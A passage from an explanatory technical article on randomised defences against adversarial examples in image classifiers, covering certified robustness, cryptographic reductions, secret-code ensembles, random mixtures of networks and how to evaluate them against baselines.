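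Their second objection is that adversarial samples can have certificates too. A certificate gives a distance within which the label stays the same, but it doesn't show that the label is correct. A classifier that always answers "cat" with probability 0.75 would receive a certificate for every image. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a defender cannot tell from a certificate whether someone has attacked the image.

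That conclusion is correct, but it matters less for an evaluator who starts from natural images with known labels. The evaluator can check that the classifier labels x correctly, and the certificate around x then extends that label to every x' within the radius. A deployed system receives only x', but a certificate around x' is still useful because the vote gives both images the same label if the original lies within the radius. A certified adversarial sample is therefore possible only if the adversary moved the image further than the radius, the classifier already mislabelled the original, or the confidence limit failed.

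The guarantee also covers only the images tested. Cohen and colleagues tested 500 ImageNet photographs, so their figure of 49% has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points as an estimate for similar photographs. It does not apply to a different population, such as blurred pictures from a security camera, where p(x) may be much higher even without an attack.

Publishing certificates can help an adversary by showing which regions around an image contain no successful change, so the adversary can search elsewhere. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access. A white-box adversary can compute the certificates itself, so secrecy helps only against adversaries with less access to the model.

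Cullen and colleagues also respond to the argument that partial protection is better than none. They accept that a certificate can improve security, but fear that users will take the word "guarantee" to cover more than it does and neglect other measures. Their objection is to how people present and use certificates, not to the mathematics. A developer can address much of it by reporting the distance measure, radius, failure probability and set of images with every certified accuracy.

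## Bounds that rest on a secret key

The bounds from the noise distribution assume truly random noise, but a real classifier computes its noise from a short key. An adversary with unlimited computing power could try every key, so a guarantee for the real classifier has to assume that the adversary's computing power is limited. Cryptographers prove such guarantees by reduction. They show how to turn any adversary that beats the system into a program that solves a problem they assume to be hard. The guarantee then holds as long as nobody can solve that problem in a practical amount of time.

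### From true randomness to a generator

For a pseudo-random generator, the hard problem is to tell its output from truly random numbers without knowing the key. Suppose an adversary does better against generated noise than against true randomness. The following program, a distinguisher, uses that adversary to solve the problem:

1. It receives a long list of numbers, which come either from the generator or from a truly random source.
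2. It plays the whole security game with the adversary, taking the role of the challenger and using the list wherever the classifier needs noise.
3. If the adversary reaches the threshold τ, it answers "generated". Otherwise it answers "random".

If the list came from the generator, the program answers "generated" with probability equal to the adversary's advantage against the real system. If the list was truly random, that probability is the adversary's advantage under true randomness. The difference between the two measures how well the program tells the sources apart, so

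advantage with generated noise ≤ advantage with true randomness + distinguishing advantage.

Randomized Squeezing uses a new key for every image, so the proof replaces the output of one key at a time. The last term therefore grows in proportion to the number of images the defender's machine labels. A white-box adversary's runs on its own copy don't add to this number, because it picks those keys itself. If the best attack is to guess a 128-bit key, 2⁶⁰ guesses find it with probability 2⁻⁶⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹. With 25 submissions, the total is below 10⁻¹⁹.

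The reduction does not bound the first term, which may be close to 1. In published estimates, the greedy adversary reached τ = 0.8 against Randomized Squeezing with probability at least 0.94, even at the largest noise size. A perfect generator would not lower that probability, and the white-box attack of 2020 could succeed without any flaw in the generator. The reduction helps only when the first term has its own bound. For example, the Gaussian cap of 79% on the probability of at least one success in 25 attempts rises by only a negligible amount when the noise comes from the generator, against any adversary with practical computing power.

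### Tampering with the generator

The last term is negligible only if the program uses a cryptographic generator, and machine-learning libraries usually use faster ones. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, note that PyTorch's generator, Philox, contains a cipher that its designers weakened for speed. Their attack on randomised smoothing assumes an adversary who can alter the generator inside the defender's software, and it aims to make the smoothing certificates wrong without predicting the noise.

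The NumPy library turns each 64-bit random number into a Gaussian value in three steps. Eight bits select a horizontal strip of the bell curve, one bit sets the sign, and the remaining 55 bits set the position within the strip. In one version of the attack, Dahiya and colleagues changed the sign bit so that every noise value was positive. They then certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with 10,000 draws each. For 28% of the images whose label stayed the same, the certified radius was more than 1.5 times the radius obtained with unaltered noise. In the worst case, it was 81 times as large.

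The 28% is more serious than the factor of 81, because it means that many certificates covered distances at which adversarial samples could exist. The factor of 81 came from an image whose correct radius was small. With 10,000 draws, no certificate can exceed 3.20σ, so that radius was at most 0.04σ.

A milder version, which made only some of the negative values positive, still inflated 9% of the radii by more than half. Three tests from the US standards institute NIST could detect it only with more than 100,000 bits per test, although the recommended minimum is 100. A test of whether 5,000 finished noise values followed a bell curve also detected this version, but missed a mild version of another attack.

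Dahiya and colleagues argue that a cryptographic generator may not be enough for machine learning, because an attacker could also interfere with the step that turns its output into Gaussian noise. The reduction covers this step, since the distinguisher can run the same code on its list, but it doesn't protect against an adversary who has changed the code. Dahiya and colleagues consider such access realistic, citing a standard generator in which the US National Security Agency planted a backdoor.

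### A secret code for the classes

A defender can also build the secret into the classifier itself. In *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, Shi, Hsu and Bishop combine M binary networks, each trained on a different secret relabelling of the classes:

1. For each network, the defender tosses a coin for every class and relabels all images of that class +1 or −1. One network might have to separate cats, ships and frogs from the other seven classes of CIFAR-10, and the next might have to separate cats, dogs, birds and lorries from the other six.
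2. The defender trains each network on its relabelled images.
3. Each class now has a codeword, which is the list of the M signs it received. The table of codewords is the secret key.
4. To label an image, the classifier collects the M outputs and finds the class whose codeword differs from them in the fewest places. If there are fewer than rM differences, it returns that class. Otherwise it abstains.

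In this section, r is the match threshold, not the random input of a draw. Everything except the table is public, including the training images and the training program. With ten classes and M = 1,000, the table contains 10,000 secret bits.

The codewords of two classes differ in about half of their places. With M = 1,000 and r = 0.05, the classifier labels an altered cat photograph "lorry" only if the outputs differ from the lorry codeword in fewer than 50 places. The adversary must therefore flip the outputs of nearly all of the roughly 500 networks that separate cats from lorries and leave nearly all the other outputs unchanged, without knowing which networks are in which group.

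### The game and the bound

The security game has two rounds and one challenge image, which the classifier labels correctly. In the first round, the adversary submits all its queries at once and then receives their labels, so no query can depend on an earlier answer. In the second round, it submits an altered version of the challenge image and wins if the classifier returns a wrong label. The adversary loses if the classifier abstains.

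The proof reduces an attack on the whole classifier to an attack on a single random binary network. Take a network that has cats and lorries on opposite sides and the other eight classes on random sides. Let β be the failure rate of an altered cat photograph, meaning the probability, over the random sides, that the alteration doesn't flip the network's output. The theorem says that if an adversary wins the game with probability s, one can use it to find an alteration with a failure rate of

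β < 2(r + √(ln(1/s)/(2M))).

The security assumption is that no allowed alteration has a very low failure rate. If every alteration has a failure rate of at least β, and r is less than β/2, the inequality can be turned round to give

s ≤ exp(−2M(β/2 − r)²).

The formula comes from counting mismatches with the lorry codeword. At any given position, the cat and lorry codewords have the same sign with probability ½, and in that case the altered image might always match the lorry's sign. Otherwise the signs are opposite, and the altered image matches only if the alteration flips the network's output, which happens with probability at most 1 − β. The probability of a match is therefore at most ½ + ½(1 − β) = 1 − β/2, so the expected number of mismatches is at least βM/2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent outcomes, limits the probability of fewer than rM mismatches.

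For M = 1,000, β = 0.2 and r = 0.05, the adversary expects at least 100 mismatches and needs fewer than 50. The bound is

exp(−2,000 × 0.05²) = exp(−5) ≈ 0.007.

This bound covers one target class. For an untargeted attack, the proof multiplies it by the number of wrong classes, but the theorem omits this factor. With nine wrong classes, the bound should be 0.06. The omission matters little because Hoeffding's inequality is very loose here. The exact binomial probability of fewer than 50 mismatches is about 3 × 10⁻⁹, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ for all nine classes.

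The result depends far more on β. At β = 0.15 the formula gives 0.29, and at β = 0.1 it gives 1, which means no protection. The defender can't make up for a low β by choosing a very small r, because r must exceed the binary networks' error rate on ordinary images. Otherwise the classifier will abstain on too many of those images. Shi and colleagues note that adversarial training is therefore poorly suited to their design, because it usually raises this error rate.

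The formal assumption is that if β shrinks as the number of classes grows, it does so more slowly than any inverse power of that number. This gives no definite bound on β for a problem with ten classes, so an evaluator has to measure it. The assumption places no limit on the adversary's computing power. Unlike the generator argument, this bound relies on the adversary not knowing the table.

### What the queries reveal

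Queries could reveal part of the table, so the proof has to rule this out. According to the proof, removing any one network would almost never change the answer to a query, so the answers reveal almost nothing about that network's relabelling. For ten classes, M = 1,000 and r = 0.05, the stated probability of a change is below 10⁻²⁰⁰ per query.

This step appears to be wrong because it treats the M outputs as unrelated to the codewords, but for a picture of a cat they closely follow the cat's codeword. Suppose the adversary queries a blurred cat photograph that each network gets wrong with probability 0.05. The number of mismatches will then be close to the threshold of 50. About 6% of the time, a single network's output can determine whether the result is "cat" or an abstention, so such queries reveal something about the table.

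A weaker bound still holds. An adversary without queries could guess all the answers in advance. With ten classes and abstention, each query has 11 possible answers, so the guesses are all correct with probability 1/11 raised to the number of queries. Each query can therefore multiply the chance of winning by at most 11. Starting from a chance of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ without queries, the bound is 0.4% after five queries and 49% after seven. This argument also works when each query depends on the previous answers, but it covers only a handful of queries, while the theorem was supposed to cover a very large number.

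### The tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10

To check the assumption on CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues trained 40 random binary networks. They used two gradient attacks on an ordinary ten-class network to alter test images by up to 8 brightness steps per value, then counted how often the alterations also flipped the binary networks' outputs. For most pairs of classes, the alterations failed to flip the outputs often enough to support the assumption.

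Frogs were the exception, because many images altered so that the ordinary network classified them as frogs also flipped the outputs of nearly all the binary networks. The suggested explanation is that a network learns to detect frogs separately, whichever classes are grouped with them. For these images β is close to 0 and the theorem gives no protection, so an adversary who can choose the target class would choose "frog".

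The estimates of β for individual images are also imprecise, because only about 20 of the 40 networks have a given pair of classes on opposite sides. If an alteration fails on four of those 20, the estimate is 0.2, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.44, and the example bound is useless at the lower end of that range.

A larger problem is that the attacks never targeted the binary networks. Since the training data and program are public, an adversary can train its own collection of networks with random relabellings and search for an alteration that flips the outputs of as many as possible. This is expectation over transformation with random keys in place of random noise, and it directly minimises β. The attack with 30 guessed keys on a block-shuffling defence used the same idea. Until someone tries this attack on the binary networks, the measured β is only an upper bound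 on the lowest failure rate an adversary can achieve.

The second experiment attacked the complete classifier on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs). The adversary trained a two-layer substitute network on the classifier's answers over ten rounds of queries, then altered each image with a single gradient step. The theorem covers only one round of queries. The classifier resisted well when r was small, but a single gradient step on a two-layer network is a weak attack, especially on CIFAR-10.

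The scoring also favours a small r. An abstention on an attacked image counts as a success for the defender, so a smaller r can only raise the accuracy under attack. Abstaining counts as an error only on ordinary images, and the game itself never penalises it.

Attacks on a similar defence show how much depends on keeping the table secret. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines a 2019 defence by Verma and Swami that also combines several networks through codewords, but without a secret key. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that a modified gradient attack greatly reduced that defence's robustness in the white-box setting. The design of the code still makes some difference, since *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) finds that independent networks and well-separated codewords help. The random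 table provides both, but a white-box adversary who learned the table would face an ordinary deterministic classifier.

### One key compared with fresh noise

The defender draws the codeword table once and keeps it, whereas the "key-based randomness" of Sharad and colleagues is fresh for every image. When the table is fixed, a success probability of 0.007 means that an altered image works against 0.7% of the tables the defender might have drawn, so resubmitting it to the same system does not help the adversary. If the randomness were fresh each time, the same probability would give the adversary about a 50% chance of at least one success in 100 submissions.

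A single unlucky kept table could let an adversary succeed on 25 different images, so the bound on 25 successes is still 0.7%, compared with less than 10⁻⁵⁴ for fresh noise. An adversary can also learn about a kept table by querying the classifier. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that make tens of thousands of queries, each based on the last, although such attacks need only the returned labels.

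A leaked table is also hard to replace. Carlini and colleagues want any secret in a defence to be easy to change, but replacing the table means training all M networks again. With fresh noise, a leaked key affects only one image.

### Attackers and defenders with limited computing power

The work on secret codewords still depends on an untested number, β. Cryptographers have asked whether a classifier's robustness could rest on a standard assumption instead, so that adversarial samples exist but nobody can find them in practice. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues say that a classifier has computational risk R if every attacker with polynomial computing power wins with probability at most R plus a negligible term. "Polynomial" means that the attacker's resources grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and "negligible"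 means that the term shrinks faster than any such power grows. R allows for ordinary errors, whereas Villa and colleagues subtract them from the advantage.

They then construct a classifier that meets the definition by taking any existing classifier and attaching a digital signature to every input. A signature is a short string that only the holder of a private key can produce, but anyone with the matching public key can check. The classifier returns a label only if the signature is valid. An adversary who alters the input would have to forge a new signature, which is infeasible with limited computing power. With unlimited computing power, the adversary could find one by trying every possibility.

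The adversary could also replace the public key with its own and sign the altered image. To prevent this, the input stores the public key in an error-correcting code, which makes the key longer but lets it be decoded correctly even after many changes. Replacing the key would take more changes than the distortion limit allows.

This construction refuses to answer when it detects tampering. A second construction always gives a label, but works only for a specially built task with two labels. Inputs labelled 1 contain many copies of a valid signature, and inputs labelled 0 contain an invalid one. The classifier answers 1 if it finds any valid copy. An adversary can't spoil all the copies within the distortion limit, and a computationally limited adversary can't forge a valid signature. The classifier's error is almost zero against computationally limited adversaries and at least 50% against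 unlimited ones.

Both constructions rely on the signature for protection, not on recognising the image. A photograph from an unknown camera has no signature to check. Garg and colleagues leave open whether limits on an adversary's computing power can protect a natural task such as image classification.

Conversely, they prove that if a classifier is noticeably safer against limited attackers than against unlimited ones, finding its adversarial samples must be a hard problem whose solutions are easy to check. Under mild conditions, one can use such a classifier to generate puzzles that nearly always have a solution but that no efficient program can solve. If such puzzles exist, then P ≠ NP, so a proof that a classifier has this kind of security must rest on an unproved assumption, as proofs about encryption do.

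Limited computing power can also hurt the defender. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) constructs tasks where the training data contain enough information to identify a robust classifier, but finding it takes too much computation in a restricted model of learning. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the result to all efficient learners under a standard cryptographic assumption. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) adds tasks for which even running a robust classifier takes too much computation. It also shows that tasks on which robust learning is computationally hard yield new cryptographic tools.

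More recent work lets the attacker submit any input, with no limit on distortion. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares defences that flag adversarial inputs with defences that may also correct the answers. For classification, a defender who has either kind can build the other. To turn a correcting defence into a detector, the defender flags every input on which the corrected label differs from the original classifier's label. An input has only one correct label, so if the two labels differ, at least one is wrong.

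A revised version of the work proves that every learnable task with two labels has either a strong attack or a defence, provided that the stronger side has roughly the square of the other side's computing power. Suppose an efficient learner can reach an error below 1%, with 99% confidence. Then at least one of the following exists:

- **A transferable attack.** Its inputs make every weaker defender err at least 10% of the time, and no weaker defender flags them at a rate that differs from the rate for natural inputs by a full percentage point.
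- **A defence.** Against every weaker attacker, the published classifier errs on less than 25% of the attacker's inputs, or a test flags those inputs at a rate that differs from the natural rate by at least 0.005 percentage points.

The proof treats attack and defence as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Each side has a nearly optimal strategy of picking at random from a fairly small set of programs, and the winning side's strategy provides the attack or the defence. The defence is therefore randomised too, and it also uses a private coin toss to choose between two tests. But its guarantee is weak, because a difference of 0.005 percentage points is five extra flags in 100,000 inputs, too few to identify any particular input as an attack.

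Gluch and Goldwasser also describe a task for which the attack exists if public-key encryption is secure. Each natural input contains a public key, a bit and an encryption of the same bit, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. A classifier can label every natural input correctly by learning to read the unencrypted bit. The attacker encrypts a random bit and puts an independent random bit next to it. No efficient classifier can then do better than guessing, or tell such an input from a natural one. Fresh noise and secret keys don't help, because the definition already allows the defender to use them. It is unknown whether photographs allow an attack this strong.

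## Judging whether the randomness helped

Whether the randomness helped depends on what the defender would have used instead. An attack gives a lower bound on the randomised classifier's worst-case error and a proof gives an upper bound, but neither is enough to judge the benefit without a comparison to that alternative.

### Choosing a baseline

An evaluator can compare a randomised classifier with at least four alternatives, and each comparison answers a different question.

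| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The same model without noise | Does adding noise to this model help? |
| The same defence with a fixed seed | Does it help that the noise is unpredictable? |
| A majority vote over many draws | Is one draw better than averaging the noise out? |
| The best deterministic classifier of comparable cost | Should the defender use randomness at all? |

Sharad and colleagues use the first comparison to define an effective defence. It is the easiest comparison to make, but it overstates the benefit of a defence that starts from a weak model, as 5-bit squeezing did on ImageNet.

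The fixed-seed comparison keeps every processing step and removes only the unpredictability. If accuracy under attack stays the same, as it did for randomised smoothing with a handful of noisy copies, the noise must be helping in another way, such as masking small changes. The vote uses the same noise but needs many runs of the network. The last baseline takes the most work, because the evaluator has to look for a good deterministic competitor, such as a larger network or several networks with averaged outputs, and count its computation and memory.

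The evaluator has to generate new adversarial samples for each baseline. On any fixed list of samples, the randomised classifier's expected error is the average of its errors over all values of r, so at least one fixed value of r does no worse. Von Oswald, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers*, derive this from Yao's minimax principle, a standard result about randomised algorithms. Randomness can therefore help only against an adversary who chooses new samples for each classifier.

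Training can also distort the comparison. Von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers to memorise a list too long for their memory. They gave some models a random seed and others always the same seed. Within each group, they trained some models for average performance and others mainly for the hardest lists, to separate the effect of the seed from that of the training. Among the models trained mainly for the hardest lists, those with a fixed seed always failed on some lists, while those with varying seeds had some chance of success on every list. A majority vote over many seeds did best, with almost perfect recall.

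### Two networks that no single image can fool

The basic argument for randomness needs only two networks, A and B, that both label the cat photograph correctly. Within the distortion limit, there is an image x'_A that fools A and an image x'_B that fools B, but no image fools both.

| | Defender uses A | Defender uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary submits x'_A | wrong label | right label |
| Adversary submits x'_B | right label | wrong label |

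If the defender always uses A, the adversary submits x'_A and succeeds every time, so the error under attack is 1. The same is true of B. No image the adversary can submit fools both networks, so if the defender chooses between them by tossing a fair coin for each query, the error is 1/2. A biased coin gives a higher error. For example, if the defender uses A 70% of the time, x'_A succeeds 70% of the time.

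This gain depends on the adversary choosing its image before the coin toss. An adversary that sees the result first, or can predict it from a leaked seed, submits x'_A when the coin picks A and x'_B when it picks B, and the error is 1 again.

The opposite order favours the defender. If the defender knows the adversary will use x'_A, it uses B and makes no error. The adversary can prevent this by tossing a coin of its own, which brings the error back to 1/2. The two strategies then form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its odds, even if it knows the other's.

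*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version. If both sides may randomise, the lowest error that the classifier can guarantee equals the highest error that the adversary can guarantee, though the classifier may only be able to get arbitrarily close to it. The paper also shows that an adversary who knows the classifier's odds gains nothing from randomising, because a best x' exists for each input. A white-box evaluator therefore doesn't need to search for randomised attacks. Randomising helps an adversary who has to choose without knowing the classifier's odds. This is the case in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016), where spam or malware filters and their attackers choose their odds simultaneously.

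The number of attempts matters as much as the order. If the defender tosses the coin again for each query, a second attempt raises the adversary's chance of succeeding at least once from 1/2 to 3/4. If the defender tosses the coin once and keeps the result, the adversary is certain to succeed by submitting x'_A and then x'_B.

### How much mixing can gain

A classifier that picks one of several networks at random for each query is called a mixture. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a mixture of two networks helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the adversarial risks of the two networks (their average errors under the best attack). Let D be the share of inputs like the cat photograph, on which the adversary can fool either network but never both with the same image. Mixing beats the better network if and only if

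D > |η₁ − η₂|.

The best mixture then uses each network half the time, and its risk is (η₁ + η₂ − D)/2. For example, with risks of 50% and 60% and D = 20%, the mixture has a risk of 45%. With D = 5%, an equal mixture would have a risk of 52.5%, so the defender should use the first network alone.

Either equal odds or the more robust network alone will always do at least as well as any other odds. Moving from equal odds towards the more robust network reduces errors on some inputs but increases them on the D inputs, because there the adversary attacks whichever network the defender uses more often. Both effects grow at a constant rate, so if the reduction is larger than the increase, the defender should use only the more robust network. Otherwise it should stay at equal odds.

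Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, give a formula for any number of networks:

risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − average matching penny gap.

The gap is named after matching pennies, a coin game with the same structure as the table above. For one input, it is the total probability of the networks that the adversary can fool separately, minus the largest total probability of the networks that it can fool with a single image. For the cat photograph, this is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. In one example from the paper, no linear classifier has a risk below 1/3, but an equal mixture of two linear classifiers has a risk of 1/4. The average gap is therefore 1/12, so one-sixth of the inputs behave like the cat photograph.

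A mixture's risk never exceeds the average of its members' risks, so mixing equally robust networks does not increase the risk from a single attack attempt. But a mixture can have a lower risk than that average and still have a higher risk than its best member.

### The 2020 mixture and its re-test

The best-known argument for mixtures is a theorem by Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They proved that for any deterministic classifier, some mixture does better in the worst case. The theorem applies to two-class problems with a deterministic adversary that is penalised either for each input it alters or for the size of the change.

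The proof requires a penalty for altering an image. Suppose a success is worth 1 to the adversary and the penalty is 0.3. Against a deterministic classifier, the adversary gains 0.7 from a successful alteration. Now suppose the defender uses that classifier 80% of the time and, for the other 20%, a second one designed to resist the best attack on the first. An alteration that fools only the first classifier has an expected gain of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. One that fools only the second has an expected gain of 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the adversary won't make it. EV-CSA has no penalty for alterations within the distortion limit, so the theorem doesn't apply.

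Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues also built a mixture of two networks for CIFAR-10. The first, used 80% of the time, was trained on adversarial samples (adversarial training). The second had ordinary training on samples that fooled the first. At an L∞ limit of 8/255, they reported that the mixture had 55% accuracy under attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 80%, compared with 83%.

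A short calculation would have cast doubt on the 55%. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2023 analysis, the second network had no robustness at all, so the adversary could fool it on every image. Suppose the first network was as vulnerable as the adversarially trained one in the comparison. The adversary can then fool it on 58% of images, and each of these attacks succeeds at least 80% of the time. On the other 42%, the adversary attacks the second network and succeeds 20% of the time. The error is therefore at least

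0.58 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.2 = 54.8%,

and the accuracy at most 45.2%. The attack used in the evaluation had missed samples that were easy to find by attacking one network at a time. Any evaluator of a mixture can make the same check.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, explain why the attack missed adversarial examples. It followed the gradient of the average loss, which can lead to a point between two weaknesses where neither network fails. Suppose the adversary may move an image by an L2 distance of ε, and the boundaries of two linear classifiers lie 0.8ε away in perpendicular directions. Moving the image ε straight towards either boundary crosses it and fools that classifier. Moving it ε diagonally between them covers only 0.71ε towards each boundary, so it fools neither. The adversary can therefore achieve a misclassification probability of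 1/2, but the attack gives an estimate of 0. Taking more draws doesn't help, because the average gradient is already exact.

Their own attack, ARC, takes the networks one at a time, starting with the most frequently used. It adjusts the image to fool each one, and keeps the adjustment only if the mixture's overall accuracy doesn't rise. They tested ARC on CIFAR-10 with five network designs. Under the old attack the mixture had appeared about 15 points more accurate than a single adversarially trained network, but under ARC it was less accurate.

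The 2023 condition explains why there was so little to gain. The second network's risk was 1, so mixing could help only if D exceeded 1 − η₁, or 42% of all images. Few image sets would meet that condition, because an alteration that fools one network often fools another. Researchers are also still developing attacks designed for mixtures. *Lattice Climber Attack* (Heredia, Négrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) proposes another one.

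### When a deterministic classifier does as well

A mixture that beats each of its members may still not beat every deterministic classifier. Meunier and colleagues give an example with inputs on a line. Half the inputs are at 0 and are labelled "negative". The other half are split between −1 and +1 and are labelled "positive". The adversary can move any input by up to 1. Network A outputs "positive" only for inputs below −1/2, and network B only for inputs above +1/2.

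Each network alone has an adversarial risk of 1. An equal mixture has a risk of 3/4, because the adversary fools it half the time on inputs at 0 and always on the others, by moving them to 0. A classifier that always answers "negative" has a lower risk than the mixture, 1/2, even though it is useless as a detector.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved in 2023 that something similar happens in every two-class problem. Any randomised classifier defines a set of deterministic rules, one for each threshold from 0 to 1, that answer "positive" whenever the probability of a "positive" draw exceeds the threshold. The average adversarial risk of these rules is no higher than that of the randomised classifier, so at least one of them does as well or better. In the example, thresholds below 1/2 give a rule with risk 1, and the rest give the constant answer with risk 1/2. The average over all thresholds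 is 3/4, which equals the risk of the mixture.

The best threshold for turning a randomised classifier's draws into a single label may not be 1/2. Suppose that under the worst alteration, a classifier labels cats "cat" on 40% of draws and dogs "cat" on 10% of draws, and half the images show cats. A single draw has an error of (60% + 10%)/2 = 35%. A majority vote labels every image "dog", so its error is 50%. A rule that labels an image "cat" when more than 25% of its draws are "cat" makes no errors. An evaluator who compares a two-class defence only with a majority vote can miss a much better deterministic rule, though applying that rule takes many draws per image.

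With three or more classes, a randomised classifier can beat every deterministic one. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five equally likely images, each of a different class, arranged in a ring. Any two neighbours are close enough that the adversary can turn both into the same altered image.

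- A deterministic classifier must give each shared image one label, so it can protect only one of the two neighbours. Around a ring of five it can protect at most two images, and its risk is 3/5.
- A randomised classifier can answer each shared image with either neighbour's label, half the time each. Every image then has a misclassification probability of 1/2, and so the risk is 1/2.

Two classes can't form such a ring, because the labels would have to alternate around an odd number of images.

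The difference can be much larger. Suppose ten images have different classes, and the adversary can turn any two of them, but no three, into the same altered image. A deterministic classifier can protect only one, so its risk is 90%, while the randomised risk is again at most 50%. This arrangement is possible with an L2 limit but not with an L∞ limit, where if every two images can be turned into the same altered image, all ten can. Rings are possible with both limits, and the 2025 paper uses larger networks of conflicts to bring the difference close to 1/2 under either.

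These examples probably have little bearing on ordinary photographs, because they all need differently labelled images within 2ε of each other. At a limit of 8/255, two photographs of different classes would have to agree to within 16/255 in every pixel value, which must be rare. If no such pair exists in a finite set of images, some deterministic classifier has an adversarial risk of 0 on that set, and randomness cannot lower it further. Nobody knows how to train such a classifier in practice, so any gain from randomness on CIFAR-10 most likely reflects the limits of the networks that people can train.

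### Averaging or unpredictability

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* recommends that defences against white-box adversaries avoid randomness where possible. Its fixed-seed tests suggested that averaging and denoising helped, rather than unpredictability. Ahmadi and colleagues add a practical reason, which is that the same input should always get the same label when the decision is critical.

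Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) separate the two explanations better than most. They built mixtures with BARRE, a new method that trains each added network to resist attacks on the existing mixture. They compared these mixtures with deterministic ensembles, which run every network and average the outputs. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the ARC attack, at an L∞ limit of 8/255.

| Network design | One network | Random choice of four | Average of four |
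|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 41.99% | 46.44% | 46.34% |
| MobileNetV1 | 46.22% | 49.38% | 49.36% |
| ResNet-18 | 48.7% | 52.13% | 52.15% |
| Network runs per image | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The mixtures and ensembles in the table used different training methods, but another comparison used the same four ResNet-18 networks for both. Averaging them gave 52.15%, and picking one at random gave 51.82%. Having four different networks evidently added about three points, whichever way the defender combined them. Picking one at random took a quarter of the computation that averaging did, although the defender still has to train and store all four.

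The mixture of four ResNet-20 networks was also about as accurate as MobileNetV1, a larger single network that needs almost four times as many operations per image. This is good evidence that unpredictability can help when computation is scarce. However, the gains are small compared with what theory allows. Five networks that each have a risk of 58% could form a mixture with a risk of 11.6% if no image fooled more than one of them. The best mixture of five ResNet-20 networks had a risk of 52.65%.

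Both sides can be right about the same classifier because they make different assumptions:

- **The set of classifiers.** If the defender can use any deterministic rule, randomness adds nothing in two-class problems. If the defender has only a few trained networks and can run just one per image, a random choice can be the best option.
- **The order of moves.** Every gain from a mixture requires the adversary to commit to x' before the draw. Both sides usually accept this for fresh randomness, but it fails if the seed leaks.
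- **The number of attempts.** Gnecco Heredia and colleagues say explicitly in their 2023 paper that they study expected accuracy, not an adversary with many attempts.

Whether a mixture improves robustness can depend on how many attempts the adversary gets. With unlimited attempts, an adversary can try one altered image against each network until it reaches a network that the image fools. It eventually succeeds on every image for which it can fool any member, so the mixture does no better than its least robust member. Averaging the networks' outputs avoids this because the result is the same on every attempt. But an average can be less robust than its least robust member, which a mixture never is in a single attempt.

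### A worked verdict

Suppose a photo-sharing site classifies each upload as permitted or banned using one of three networks, chosen at random. An evaluator takes 1,000 banned pictures and searches for the best alteration of each. No alteration works on 400 of them. The best alteration fools one network on 200, two networks on 100 and all three on 300. When attacked on its own, each network fails on 500 pictures.

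For a single attempt, the expected number of failures is 200/3 + 100 × 2/3 + 300 ≈ 433. A majority vote fails whenever the adversary fools at least two networks, which happens on 400 pictures.

| Filter | Network runs | Error, 1 attempt | Error, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same network | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Random choice of three | 1 | 43.3% | 60% |
| Majority vote of three | 3 | 40% | 40% |

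Fixing the draw leaves a single network, so the first row serves as both the no-noise and the fixed-seed baseline.

Under the first threat model, the site closes an account after one refused upload and opening a new account is expensive, so the adversary gets one attempt per picture. If the site can run only one network per upload, the random choice lowers the error by 6.7 percentage points, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points from the choice of pictures. The evaluator should still check whether one better-trained network of the same size gets below 43.3%. If the site can run three networks per upload, the vote is better. A stricter rule, refusing any picture that at least one network classifies as banned, would cut the error to 30% but also refuse more permitted pictures.

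Under the second threat model, an account can upload the same picture 20 times. An alteration that fools one network in three then has a 99.97% chance of getting through at least once, so the random filter fails on practically all 600 pictures that have a working alteration. The site would do better to use the same network every time.
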